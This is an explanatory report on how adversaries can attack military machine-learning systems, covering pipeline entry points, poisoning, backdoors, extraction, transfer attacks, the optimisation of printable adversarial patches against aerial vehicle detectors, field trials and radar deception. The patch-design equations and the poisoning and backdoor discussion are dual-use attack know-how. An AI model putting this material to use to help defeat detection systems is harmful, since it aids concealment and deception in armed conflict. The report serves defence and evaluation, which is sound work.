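# How adversaries can attack military machine learning through sensors, communication links and data labelling

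## What are the parts of a military machine-learning pipeline, and where can an adversary reach them?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a program that distinguishes trucks from tractors, a developer collects thousands of images, labels each one correctly, and runs an algorithm that adjusts a mathematical model until its answers mostly match the labels. Armed forces apply machine learning to drone video, radar images, sonar and intercepted speech. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack and protect such models.

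A model in military service is part of a chain of equipment and people, usually called the pipeline. An adversary who never gets near the model may still reach the camera that feeds it, the radio that carries its images, the disk that stores them or the person who labels them. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019) diagrams this pipeline and comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military. Sensors feed a stage called data conditioning, where people and software store, clean, align and label the raw data. Algorithms then look for patterns, and a last stage presents the results to a human user. By some accounts, data conditioning takes up nearly 80% of the time spent developing an application, and it includes much of what an adversary might want to target.

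### One drone, from camera to operator

One example is a surveillance drone whose software draws boxes around vehicles. The camera records frames, and the aircraft tags each one with the time, its own position and height, and the angle of the lens. A radio link connects the aircraft to a ground station, and the model can run at either end. If it runs on a small computer aboard the drone, it processes frames that have not crossed the link. The link may then carry only the model's detections, and an adversary who corrupts it corrupts those. If the model runs on a server at the ground station, it processes whatever the link delivers, so an adversary who corrupts the link corrupts the model's input.

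The operator watches the video with the boxes drawn on it and decides what to do. Meanwhile, the ground station copies the frames into a data store. Gadepally and colleagues note that most modern decision-support systems (software that combines many data sources to advise commanders or analysts) contain five or more separate stores, for material as different as sensor feeds, analysts' reports, social media, chat and logistics records. Even the cameras in one collection can differ in compression, frame rate, colour settings and metadata. These inconsistencies make the developers' work harder and probably help an intruder, because one more small irregularity in the data draws little attention.

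Frames go from the store to annotators, the people or programs that assign labels. A label is the answer attached to a training example, here a box around part of the image, marked "truck". Developers train a model on the labelled frames, test it, and load it onto the drones.

The pipeline becomes a loop when a force sends frames from service back to the annotators and retrains its detector to keep up with changes in terrain and season. An enemy crew might fix an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed to make an image model fail, to its truck. If the detector misses the truck, the frame enters the store with no box on it. This error is a false negative (a false positive is a target reported where none exists). If the annotators start from the model's own boxes and correct them, a hurried one may pass the frame as empty. The next training run would then teach the model to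 treat the pattern as background, so the patch would affect every copy of the retrained model as well as the original flight.

The drone case is hypothetical, but the mechanism has civilian precedents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it for detectors that guard industrial control systems. Operators retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its normal readings drift. During retraining, an attacker can feed in signals that mimic a corrupted sensor, so that the detector learns to accept them and later misses a real attack. The taxonomy also lists incidents in which attackers relied on a model's owner to keep updating it. Some sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted near-copies of a ransomware family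 to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to spoil its classification.

Vassilev and colleagues also think that attacks on training are hard to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over the training process. Surveillance makes this easier, since a crew under observation contributes training images by driving past the camera. But the crew does not control the labels, so the deception also depends on someone else labelling the images wrongly.

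The retraining loop can also work against the crew. If an annotator notices the truck and boxes it, the frame becomes a correctly labelled example for training the next model. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues write in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, that updating a model against one specific attack is often trivial once somebody has found the attack. They estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and delivering the software update takes hours. They give no figure for finding the attack, which depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people spot-check. False positives tend to be found because, in the scenario the team studied, people review every reported target. A false negative gives them nothing to review, so whether the deception carries over to the next model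 depends on whether anyone looks at the frames in which the current model found nothing.

### The vocabulary of attack

Here, *x* denotes an image and *y* its label. A model *f* has adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, written together as θ. The model learns during training, when an algorithm searches for the θ that minimizes the total error over all training pairs, Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i), where the loss L measures how wrong each answer is. During inference, the system computes f_θ(x) for new images while θ stays fixed.

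In an evasion attack, the adversary leaves θ unchanged and alters the model's input at inference, looking for a change δ that makes the output f_θ(x + δ) wrong. The change is either too slight for people to notice or restricted to one patch of the scene. In a poisoning attack, the adversary changes some of the training images, their labels or both, so that training produces a different θ and the model learns something false.

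A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. The poisoned model answers correctly on ordinary images, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor, but it gives the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. To attack the drone this way, somebody must plant the trigger in the training set, perhaps years before a war, and somebody else must display it to the drone's camera during the war.

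In an extraction attack, the attacker submits inputs to a model, records the outputs and uses them to infer the model's design or weights. The attacker generally cannot make an exact copy, but an imitation that performs about as well can be enough, because extraction is mostly a step towards a better evasion attack. Few drone detectors let an enemy submit queries, but a captured aircraft with the model still aboard might.

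Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the model, while in a black-box attack the attacker has no access to its internals but may be able to submit queries. Most real adversaries would fall between the two, in a range the literature calls gray-box. Black-box attacks are possible because of transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was designed against. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to design an attack, and then tries that attack on the real target. This often works, and researchers explain it partly by the similar boundaries that different models trained for the same task draw between their classes.

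These terms are easy to confuse, even for specialists. Two papers can describe a sticker that makes a model read a stop sign as a speed limit and mean different attacks. If the developers trained the model on honest data and the sticker exploits a weakness it happened to have, the attack is evasion. Vassilev and colleagues discuss stickers on road signs under that heading. If someone taught the model in advance that this sticker means "speed limit", the attack is a backdoor. Gadepally and colleagues give a stop-sign sticker as their example of data poisoning. The attacks differ in the model's history and in the access the attacker once had, though a photograph of the sign would look much the same in either case.

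### Where an adversary can get in

Shaza Arif, writing in December 2025 for The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence, lists three targets: data-capturing sensors, communication links, and the points where a force stores and labels data. The list is the most useful part of the article because it follows the layout of a military system. Arif also briefly defines poisoning, evasion and extraction, in substantial agreement with NIST, and suggests how such attacks might matter in war. Evasion could impair radar in the air, poisoning could leave a sonar model unable to tell friendly ships from hostile ones, and corrupted battlefield awareness on land could misdirect strikes. She cites no case in which an adversary has done any of these.

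In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues instead sort attacks by the stage of learning, the attacker's knowledge and the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong answers or extract confidential information from it. They also list six attacker capabilities. Five are control of the training data, control of the model's parameters, control of the test data that arrives at inference, control of the source code, and the ability to send queries, which may be all the attacker has. The other, "label limit", is a restriction that applies when the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels, as with the crew that drives past the camera.

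This list is incomplete for military use. "Control of test data" covers both a crew that paints its own truck and an intruder who rewrites video inside a military network, although they need very different resources. The taxonomy also leaves attacks on the platforms that host a model to ordinary cybersecurity, so it does not cover a jammed radio link.

The older Lincoln Laboratory scheme, from 2019, fills part of the gap. Gadepally and colleagues describe an attack along three dimensions: access (what the adversary knows about the system and can reach), agenda (what the adversary wants, from lowering the model's confidence to taking control of the system) and attack pipeline (where in the chain the attack happens). They present these as rough guidelines that overlap. The scheme gives far less detail than NIST's about how any given attack works, but it identifies where the attack happens,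 which an officer needs to know to guard against it. The table combines the two approaches for the drone. The locations come from Arif and Lincoln Laboratory, and the terms for stage and effect come from NIST.

| Entry point | Access the adversary needs | Stage affected | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene in front of the camera | Physical control of the vehicle or its surroundings; no network access | Inference; training too, if the frames return as examples | Missed vehicle, wrong class or false detection |
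| Sensors, including the position receiver | A transmitter or light source within reach of the sensor, or a chance to tamper with the hardware | Inference; training too, through false metadata | Blinded camera, or a correct detection at the wrong place |
| Radio link | A transmitter in range to block it; to alter frames unnoticed, also a way past encryption and authentication | Inference | Lost, delayed or false video, or false detections |
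| Data store | A network intrusion, an insider, or influence over an outside source from which the force collects | Training | Poisoned model, possibly with a backdoor |
| Annotation | A recruited or careless annotator, a stolen account, or control of a labelling program | Training | Model that learns a false answer for one kind of object |
| Training code and purchased models | A position in the supply chain | Training | Flaw or backdoor in every system built on the product |
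| Deployed model | Queries, a captured drone, or stolen or public weights; write access to replace the file | Inference | Extraction followed by stronger evasion, or a substituted model |
| Operator's display and decision-support software | Access to the network, or to outside sources that the software reads | Inference | Bad advice built on good detections, or alarms that staff stop believing |

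The last row includes an attack that works even if the system identifies every real vehicle correctly. Zhang and colleagues point out that an adversary can use decoys to produce so many false positives that the reviewers run out of time and the force has to ignore its own system.

The attacks in the table also vary greatly in difficulty. Much academic work assumes that the attacker can alter an image's pixels directly. Zhang and colleagues observe that an adversary would first have to break into a military system's network to do this, and could do more destructive things once inside. They therefore assumed that the adversary must change physical objects or transmitted signals. Their objection to much of the literature is fair, but it doesn't rule out the digital attacks in the table. An intruder who makes small changes to the data may stay for months, as the RAND team acknowledges, and that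 could be worth more to an intelligence service than wiping a server and being discovered the same day.

### What knowledge of the model is worth

Zhang and colleagues ran a small experiment to test how much it helps an adversary to know the model. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten equally common classes such as cars, dogs and ships. The classifier was right on 73% of clean images. They then attacked it with five different levels of knowledge about the model. Except in the white-box case, the attacker had to train a substitute model and rely on attacks against it also working on the original. Every attack used the same method, which calculates how the model's error responds to each pixel and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error.

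| What the attacker knew | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and architecture, but not the weights | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten equally sized classes would score 10%, so the white-box attack left the classifier slightly worse than chance. In the bottom row, an attacker who knew nothing about the weights, the data or the design still cut accuracy to 18%, which is ten percentage points higher than under the white-box attack but too low to be useful. Blurring the attacker's training images, to imitate a rival with different cameras, raised accuracy under attack only to 20%.

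Secrecy gave the defender little protection in this experiment, and attempts to get more from it had drawbacks. One idea was to split the training data, build several models and keep the spares in reserve in case the enemy stole the one in use. But each model then learned from less data. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored 10 to 12% under the black-box attack, against 18% for a single model trained on all of it. Shuffling the pixels of every image before the model processed it made the attacks much less effective but also reduced the model's own accuracy by 20%.

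These numbers should not be applied to fielded systems. The test used a toy classifier, chosen because it trained quickly, and public models of the time scored much higher on the same images. The team suspected that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that any attacker's substitute model will resemble the target, which would inflate the black-box result. The attacker could also change every pixel digitally, which someone painting a real object cannot do. The work dates from the early 2020s and no longer shows what current models can resist. The general finding still holds that knowledge of the target helps an attacker, but lack of it may not stop one who can train a decent substitute. The team still advised the Pentagon to guard model weights and training data before other details, and to repeat the test on the models it uses.

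A military cannot keep a model's weights secret if the developer has published them. Gadepally and colleagues warned in 2019 that a sophisticated adversary could use the architecture, weights and training tools of public models. That warning is more relevant now. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their AI on its classified networks, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsmax. Two of the seven, the chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, make openly released models. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has called such models a priority, as an American alternative to China's.

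Anyone can download an openly released model. An adversary who does so has white-box knowledge of it and can rehearse attacks indefinitely on his own machines, without sending queries that the defender could log. The agreements' stated purpose is to support decision-making, so they probably concern language models more than vehicle detectors, but an adversary gains the same knowledge from an open model of either kind. A force can regain some secrecy by training the public model further on classified data. The adversary then has the model the target was built from but not the target itself, which is a gray-box position near the second row of the RAND results. Results on CIFAR-10 can't establish how much protection this gives a large modern model, so it would have to be measured directly.

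### Attacks on learning and older deceptions

Armies blinded sensors, built dummy tanks and intercepted each other's messages long before neural networks existed. Many of these methods also mislead machine-learning models, and accounts of adversarial AI tend to include them. Arif's article in The Forge, for example, lists spoofed radars, compromised communication channels and misclassified surveillance images as sources of strategic misjudgement. Only the misclassified images necessarily involve a model, and an ordinary decoy may cause even those errors.

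Attacks at every entry point in the table can be sorted by whether they depend on how the model learned or would also fool a person or a conventional system. An inflatable tank that fools an experienced analyst is an old form of deception, whether or not it also fools the detector. Jamming drowns out a signal, which leaves both the operator and the model without a picture. An adversarial patch, however, exploits patterns that the model learned in training, and a person looking at the same frame sees a truck with strange paintwork.

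A clear example of the older kind comes from radar. Zhang and colleagues describe emitters that can insert noise or false objects anywhere in the image made by a synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes gathered along a flight path. Such an emitter exploits the physics of the radar and can fool both analysts and algorithms. They conclude that an adversary with one would have no operational reason to limit himself to noise that fools only the algorithm.

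Whether something counts as an attack on machine learning depends on what causes the error, regardless of how sophisticated the attacker is or how the attack is delivered. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. A person can still recognise a slightly blurred login page, so the trick exploits what the model learned. An intruder who breaks into a data store and deletes the images has committed ordinary sabotage. If he instead changes their labels from "truck" to "tractor", he has attacked the machine learning, because the damage appears only when a model learns from those labels.

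Some cases, such as camouflage netting, fall in between. Netting makes a truck harder for everyone to see, but it may defeat a model well before it defeats an analyst. Even then, judging how much of the failure a person would share helps identify the remedy. Developers can often repair a learned weakness by training the model on examples of it, but training cannot recover an image that never arrived. For that, the force needs a better link or a different sensor.

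## How can a changed object or scene deceive a camera-based detector?

A camera-based detector generates thousands of candidate boxes for each image and gives each one an objectness score, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the model's confidence that the box contains an object. It keeps the boxes that score above a threshold, often 0.5, and discards the rest. A crew can therefore hide a truck from the drone in the previous section by pushing the score of every box around the truck below the threshold, without making the truck look like something else.

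The crew could print a pattern that a computer has optimised to fool the detector, or cover the truck with a tarpaulin or old tyres. Nearly all the research below concerns optimised patterns, but the wartime example involves tyres.

### How a computer designs a patch

Patch design reverses training: the weights stay fixed and the computer adjusts part of the image. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, give the quantity to minimise as

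L_i(P) = max(Ŝ_i^u) + δ·NPS(P) + γ·TV(P)

*P* is the patch, a grid of coloured elements. The index *i* identifies one image in *u*, the set of images the attacker uses to design the patch. Ŝ_i^u is the set of objectness scores the detector gives that image after software has pasted in the patch. max(Ŝ_i^u) is the highest of these scores, so the attack always targets the box the detector is most likely to keep. NPS(P), the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and TV(P), the total variation, penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring elements. The constants δ and γ weight these two penalties (δ stood for a change to an image earlier, but is unrelated here). L_i(P) is the total for image *i*, which the attacker tries to minimise.

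Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used the same objective and spelled out the two penalties. For printability, the computer takes the colour *p* of each element, finds the nearest colour *c* on a list of printable ones, and adds up the distances:

NPS(P) = Σ min_c ‖p − c‖

For smoothness, it compares each element with its neighbours in the next row and the next column:

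TV(P) = Σ √[(p_{j,k} − p_{j+1,k})² + (p_{j,k} − p_{j,k+1})²]

Here *j* and *k* are the row and column, and the sum runs over every element in red, green and blue separately.

The computer starts with a patch of random colours. It runs the detector on an image containing the patch, calculates how a small change in each colour value would alter the loss, and adjusts the colours to lower it. It then repeats this with other images. The calculation uses the detector's weights, so this is a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights has to rely on transfer.

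A patch designed from a single photograph would probably fail once the truck turned and the camera saw it from a different angle. During the design, the computer therefore randomly rotates and resizes the patch and varies its brightness and contrast, so that the finished pattern has a low average loss across many viewing conditions. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

That generality makes a patch much less effective, as Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) found in a simulated city in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. Their main target was a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. They chose 24 overhead frames and designed a separate printable patch for each. The model lost the vehicle in all 24, and the patches erased 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered.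 A single printable patch, designed for every vehicle and viewpoint, succeeded in 42% of the same frames and erased only 3% of the pixels outside its outline, so its effect, at least on this model, was mostly limited to the area it covered.

The evidence is mixed on whether the two penalties weaken the attack further. Woo and Lee varied the amount of smoothing on strips laid around a car in digital images. Without the smoothness penalty, the strips lowered objectness scores by 33% on average. Moderate smoothing increased the reduction to about 80%, but very heavy smoothing, which left an almost uniform colour, brought it down to 47%. A speckled pattern probably does poorly because the speckles blur together when software shrinks it to fit a small car.

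A standard list of printable colours only approximates what a particular printer can produce. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found the printed colours about 46% less saturated than requested. They then compared patches limited to the measured colours with patches that used an idealised set. In simulation, the duller patches worked better against three of six conventional segmentation models and worse against two of four detectors. The team suspected that low saturation or a small number of colours explained the gains, but rejected both ideas after testing eleven more patches. Three palettes with the same number of colours, lightness and saturation but different hues succeeded in 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% of cases, for reasons that are still unknown.

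Adding artificial weather to the images used to design a patch is also of doubtful benefit. Du and colleagues found that adding rain, fog and snow did not strengthen a patch. Woo and Lee agree, because their weather-trained patches lowered objectness scores by less than patches trained without weather. But their table also gives the detector's mean average precision, which reflects how many vehicles it finds and how many false boxes it draws, and the weather-trained patches reduced this more in every configuration. For a sheet on the roof, mean average precision fell from 56% to 4% with weather training and to 6% without it. A crew trying to hide would care more about whether the detector draws a box around their vehicle than about the average objectness score.

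### Why altitude defeats fine patterns

A detector can only react to detail that the camera records. Shrestha and colleagues express the limit as

ρ = Rg/s

*R* is the number of patch elements along one side of the patch and *s* is the length of that side in metres. The ground sample distance *g* is the width of ground that one image pixel covers, in metres per pixel. The result, ρ, is the number of patch elements that fall within the width of one pixel. For a patch with 256 elements along a side of 2.0 metres, and a camera whose pixels each cover 0.056 metres,

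ρ = 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 ≈ 7.17

Each element of the pattern is about 8 millimetres wide and each pixel covers 56 millimetres, so the camera blends about 51 elements, roughly seven across, into one colour. A pattern with 256 elements to a side therefore reaches the model as an image about 36 pixels wide, and stripes much narrower than 56 millimetres merge into a flat tone.

As the camera climbs, *g* grows in proportion to its height. With the simulated camera that Shrestha and colleagues used, 0.056 metres per pixel corresponds to a height of about 40 metres. At 20 metres ρ would be about 3.6, and at 60 metres about 10.8. The attack weakened as height increased. Against the segmentation model, seen from almost directly above, the printable patch succeeded in 69% of cases between 19 and 30 metres, 18% between 30 and 40, 7% between 40 and 50, and under 4% between 50 and 63. Each band holds only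 55 to 68 cases, but the trend is clear. Success also depended on viewing angle, because a flat patch on a roof looks narrower from the side. It fell from 29% within ten degrees of vertical to zero beyond sixty degrees.

The attacker can make the patch bigger, since doubling *s* halves ρ, but it has to fit on the truck's roof. He can also use a coarser pattern, but this gives the computer fewer values to adjust. The printability rules that Shrestha and colleagues imposed, including a ban on detail too fine for the camera, reduced the number of values the computer could adjust from 196,608 to 378 for a patch 1.2 metres wide. The attack's success rate against the segmentation model fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

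Altitude matters because it affects *g*, which also depends on the lens and the sensor. A long lens on a high-flying aircraft can record a roof, and any patch on it, as sharply as a cheap drone does at 40 metres, so no single altitude protects every camera from the patch. Zhang and colleagues, the RAND team, suggest that the defender run detectors on several enlarged and reduced copies of each image, because a patch is very unlikely to work at every scale. If that takes too much computing, they advise using a single model that can recognise targets at the smallest possible size. An attacker would then need a very large patch, which they estimate would be at least the size of a football field for long-distance surveillance. A patch that size might be practical for a depot but not for a truck.

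### What printed patches did outside the computer

The RAND team tested its patches on a Jeep Wrangler in the Californian desert. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details of what is evidently the same trial. A drone followed the Jeep around a property in Kern County and recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). Some sequences had no patches, and others had patches attached to the Jeep or laid along its route.

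The team attacked three versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector from 2015, which it had trained on satellite images, aerial pictures of cars, and drone pictures of a Humvee in a similar desert. The attack pushed each model's predictions away from those it made on a clean image, so the attacker did not need correct labels. When the team digitally pasted the patches into the detectors' training images, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models.

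Printed patches did much less. Below about 100 feet (30 metres), they interfered with the detectors' bounding boxes, and in one published example the software split the Jeep into two objects. Above that height, the camera could not resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. Hartnett and colleagues call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective", which does not quite fit the interference at close range. They also warn that they tested few of the possible settings and judged some results by eye. The detectors were also poorly suited to the desert. Even without a patch, the satellite-trained model often mistook the Jeep for a building.

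Du and colleagues had better luck on and around the streets of Adelaide. They filmed cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres over a car park. Their target was YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, which they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. Some cars carried a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof. Others stood among three printed strips, each 3.2 metres long, which left the car itself untouched. To measure the effect, the team divided a car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without it. The ratios ranged from 0.197 to 0.748, which means that the score fell by about 25% in the worst case for the attacker and 80% in the best. (The paper's text says 85%, but its table of averages does not go that far.)

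Woo and Lee compared positions for the patch and found that the best one in simulation was not the best one outdoors. Their outdoor results come from an earlier trial by Du and colleagues, whose paper the table cites, as all eleven scores and the video frame totals match. Woo and Lee added new digital tests, which the table below sets beside the older street results.

| Position of the pattern | Fall in score, digital, optimised | Fall in score, digital, random pattern | Fall in score outdoors, optimised |
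|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet on the roof | 73% | 29% | 66–80% |
| Three strips around the car | 86% | 21% | 25% and 57% |
| Two strips beside the car | 67% | 16% | Not tested |

Strips around the car worked best in the digital tests, but the roof sheet worked better on the street. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because software places the strips perfectly every time, whereas outdoors a small placement error or a change of angle alters how they line up with the car. A sheet on the roof moves with the vehicle. The explanation is reasonable but rests on only two outdoor results for the strips, both with parked cars in sunlight. In *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) also put their patterns around the target and report a strong physical effect that carried over to several aerial detectors. Attacks that alter a vehicle's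 surroundings may therefore work better than the Adelaide figures suggest.

Shrestha and colleagues printed their patch at reduced scale, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed each with and without it. Shrinking the car and the distance by the same factor leaves the car the same size in the picture, so a photograph taken close to a model can stand in for one taken from a drone. Of 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range. In those 21 pairs, the detector found the vehicle in every photograph, with or without the patch.

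Zero successes in 21 attempts does not prove that the true rate is zero. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which a run of 21 failures would happen only one time in twenty:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

The patch's simulated success rate from nearly overhead was 0.121, just under the limit. If the printed patch really worked 12.1% of the time, 21 straight failures would occur in about 7% of such experiments. The test therefore detected no transfer from simulation to print, but it could not rule out that the printed patch worked as well as predicted. The limit may also be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, under different lighting. If only the seven positions count as independent trials, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.35. One patched photograph defeated the detector, but it came from a closer position that the team had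 excluded because of its height.

### Why the results disagree

The teams differed most in how they prepared. Du and colleagues designed each patch using several hundred photographs of the street or car park where they later tested it. The RAND team designed its patches on public datasets, then tested them in a desert that none of those datasets showed exactly. An army that wanted to hide vehicles in its own depot could photograph the site with a drone in an afternoon and copy Du and colleagues' method, provided it had the detector's weights, but a moving truck would pass through places that the designer had never photographed.

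The teams also measured different things. A detector's confidence can fall without the detector missing the vehicle. In the car park, one white car kept 75% of its confidence score. If the score started at 0.9, it ended at about 0.67, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still have detected the car. Shrestha and colleagues counted a success only when the detector no longer detected the vehicle, which is a harder test and closer to what a soldier would want to know.

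Du and colleagues also did not print a random pattern for comparison. Any sheet on a car's roof changes how the car looks. In their digital tests, a roof sheet of random colours lowered scores by 29% on the side street and by 51% in the car park, so some of the outdoor effect probably came from the paper rather than the pattern. Shrestha and colleagues ran this kind of control for every attack. On four detectors in simulation, their patches caused failures in 3% to 7% of cases, and an ordinary decal of the same size accounted for between a third and nine-tenths of those failures. Given that result, the lack of an effect in the photographs is not very surprising.

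Height alone does not explain why the RAND patches stopped working. Du and colleagues recorded large effects at 60 metres, twice the height at which those patches failed, although they used a different camera, detector and patch. The results are compatible if they are read narrowly, as showing that a white-box patch can weaken an older detector at a site the attacker has studied, and that the effect can vanish when the site, scale or camera changes. The RAND team also could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that other researchers had shown their best examples. None of these trials used a military detector, so they do not establish a failure rate for one.

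### Does a patch that works in 99% of frames hide a vehicle?

Zhang and colleagues make a separate argument about video, which would apply even if an attacker solved the problems of scale. Suppose a patch hides a moving vehicle in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second. The detector then finds the vehicle in one frame out of every 100 on average, and

100 frames ÷ 30 frames per second ≈ 3.3 seconds

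They argue that clever software could build an accurate track from one sighting every 3.3 seconds. The arithmetic is correct and assumes, as an endnote states, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. On that assumption, the chance that the vehicle stays hidden for *n* frames is 0.99^n, which is about 5% for ten seconds of video and about one in 70 million for a minute. To have an even chance of staying hidden for a minute, the vehicle would need a patch that worked in 99.96% of frames.

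A patch that works in one video frame will usually work in the next, because frames a thirtieth of a second apart have nearly the same light, angle and distance. The physical tests support this. In the Adelaide car park, average scores over whole clips fell by 79% for a blue car in the shade and by 25% for a white one in the sun. If the patch's success had varied independently from frame to frame, that difference would have evened out over clips of that length. In the photographs of model vehicles, almost all of the average drop in confidence came from one of the seven camera positions.

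Clustering leaves the share of exposed frames at 1% but changes the gaps between them. If the patch fails in one-second bursts, a burst occurs about every 100 seconds on average. A drone that watches for one minute would then have a slightly better than even chance of never detecting the vehicle. In the extreme case, where conditions stay constant for a whole pass, the patch would hide the vehicle completely on 99 passes out of 100.

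The 3.3 seconds between detections is therefore an average, and the defender can't count on it in any particular minute. But clustering can also help the defender. Isolated boxes 3.3 seconds apart are hard to track because a truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 46 metres between them, and software that accepts every single-frame detection will also accept a lot of false positives. A one-second burst gives 30 consecutive boxes that move smoothly along a road, which are much more convincing as a track. Zhang and colleagues also note that the vehicle's crew can't control the camera's angle or distance. A drone that keeps changing both will break up long runs in which the attack succeeds, so the calculation is more accurate for a circling aircraft than for a fixed camera.

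### Tyres on bombers and other crude changes

Satellite photographs from 2023 show car tyres laid across the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 bombers at Engels, a Russian air base. Observers first suggested that the tyres might shield the aircraft from small drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), gave another explanation, saying that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when it has tyres on its wings.

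The photographs show where the tyres were and that people could still recognise the bombers underneath, but not why the crews put them there. Moore's remark is informed testimony that the tyres affect some models, but she did not give a detection rate or name the models. It is also unclear whether any weapon has missed a bomber because of tyres. A missile that compares its camera view with a stored picture may use conventional image matching rather than machine learning, and tyres could disrupt that too.

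The idea is still plausible. A model trained on pictures of bare aircraft relies on their outline and surface, and rows of black tyres disrupt both. The aircraft's owner does not have to optimise the tyres against a particular detector, and so needs no model weights, substitute model or printer. If the tyres fool the model but not a human analyst, they exploit what the model learned, as an adversarial patch does.

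The effect of such a change is hard to predict without testing. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, a segmentation model often missed the featureless roof of a box truck. When they put a plain grey square on the roof, the model outlined the truck more accurately in 96% of cases. The square supplied some of the visual cues that the bare roof lacked. For the same reason, a crew that piles tyres on a vehicle could make it easier to find.

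Hartnett and colleagues argue that an adversarial patch is interesting only if it beats simple alternatives, such as printouts of other objects or textures. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a roof sheet of random colours cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 20%, and an optimised sheet cut it to 6%. The random sheet therefore caused most of the drop, although it required no knowledge of the model. On the segmentation model in the simulated city, a grey square succeeded in 8% of cases, the printable patch in 13%, and a patch free of printing limits in 27%. An ordinary decorated decal succeeded in only 0.1%, so the size of the computed patch's advantage depends on which crude object it is compared with.

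Once the defender has noticed an attack, retraining the detector is often easy. In RAND's radar test, retraining restored nearly all the lost performance. To retrain against a computed patch, the defender needs pictures of that pattern. The attacker must then obtain the new weights or build a new substitute model, design another patch, and print and fit it on every vehicle. Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would keep repainting a patch the size of a football field if the other side could detect it within a few days.

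Ground crews can change a tyre deception cheaply. If a retrained model recognises bombers with tyres in neat rows, they can move the tyres or add netting. The model's developers can respond cheaply too, because the satellites that photograph the base also supply training images, and software can paste tyres in many arrangements onto old pictures of aircraft. Training on varied arrangements should help more than training on one, but the model may then raise more false alarms over other dark clutter on an airfield, and the developers would have to test for that. They would also have to get the update into the weapon, and although a server can receive a new model within hours, a missile in storage may keep the old one until someone services it.

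## How can radar, sonar and signals-intelligence models be deceived?

Paint and printed patterns barely affect a radar image, because radar measures how strongly a surface returns radio energy, rather than its colour. To deceive a radar model, an adversary has to change the energy that reaches the receiver, using reflectors, absorbing material or a transmitter of its own. Similarly, to deceive a model that processes sonar or intercepted radio, the adversary has to alter a sound or signal in a way that is still present when it reaches the sensor.

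### How synthetic aperture radar makes an image

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) flies past a scene and sends pulses out to one side. Each pulse bounces off the ground and comes back after a delay

τ = 2r/c

where *r* is the distance to the object and *c* is the speed of light. An object 4,500 metres away returns an echo after 30 microseconds, so the delay reveals the distance. But many objects lie at the same distance. To separate them, the radar uses the phase of each echo, which is its position in the wave's cycle. The phase changes with distance as 4πr/λ, where λ is the wavelength. At 9.6 gigahertz, λ is about 3.1 centimetres, and a change of 1.6 centimetres in distance shifts the phase by a full cycle.

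As the radar moves, its distance to each point on the ground changes slightly differently, so each point's echoes have their own sequence of phases. For each point, the processor corrects the echoes for the sequence that point should produce, then adds them up. Echoes from that point reinforce one another, while echoes from elsewhere largely cancel.

SAR images are greyscale, with strong reflectors appearing bright. Zhang and colleagues at RAND explain that man-made objects tend to stand out because they have smooth, reflective surfaces and many right angles. SAR works at night and through vegetation and snow, but its images contain so many artefacts that only trained analysts can read them, which makes it tempting to give the job to a model.

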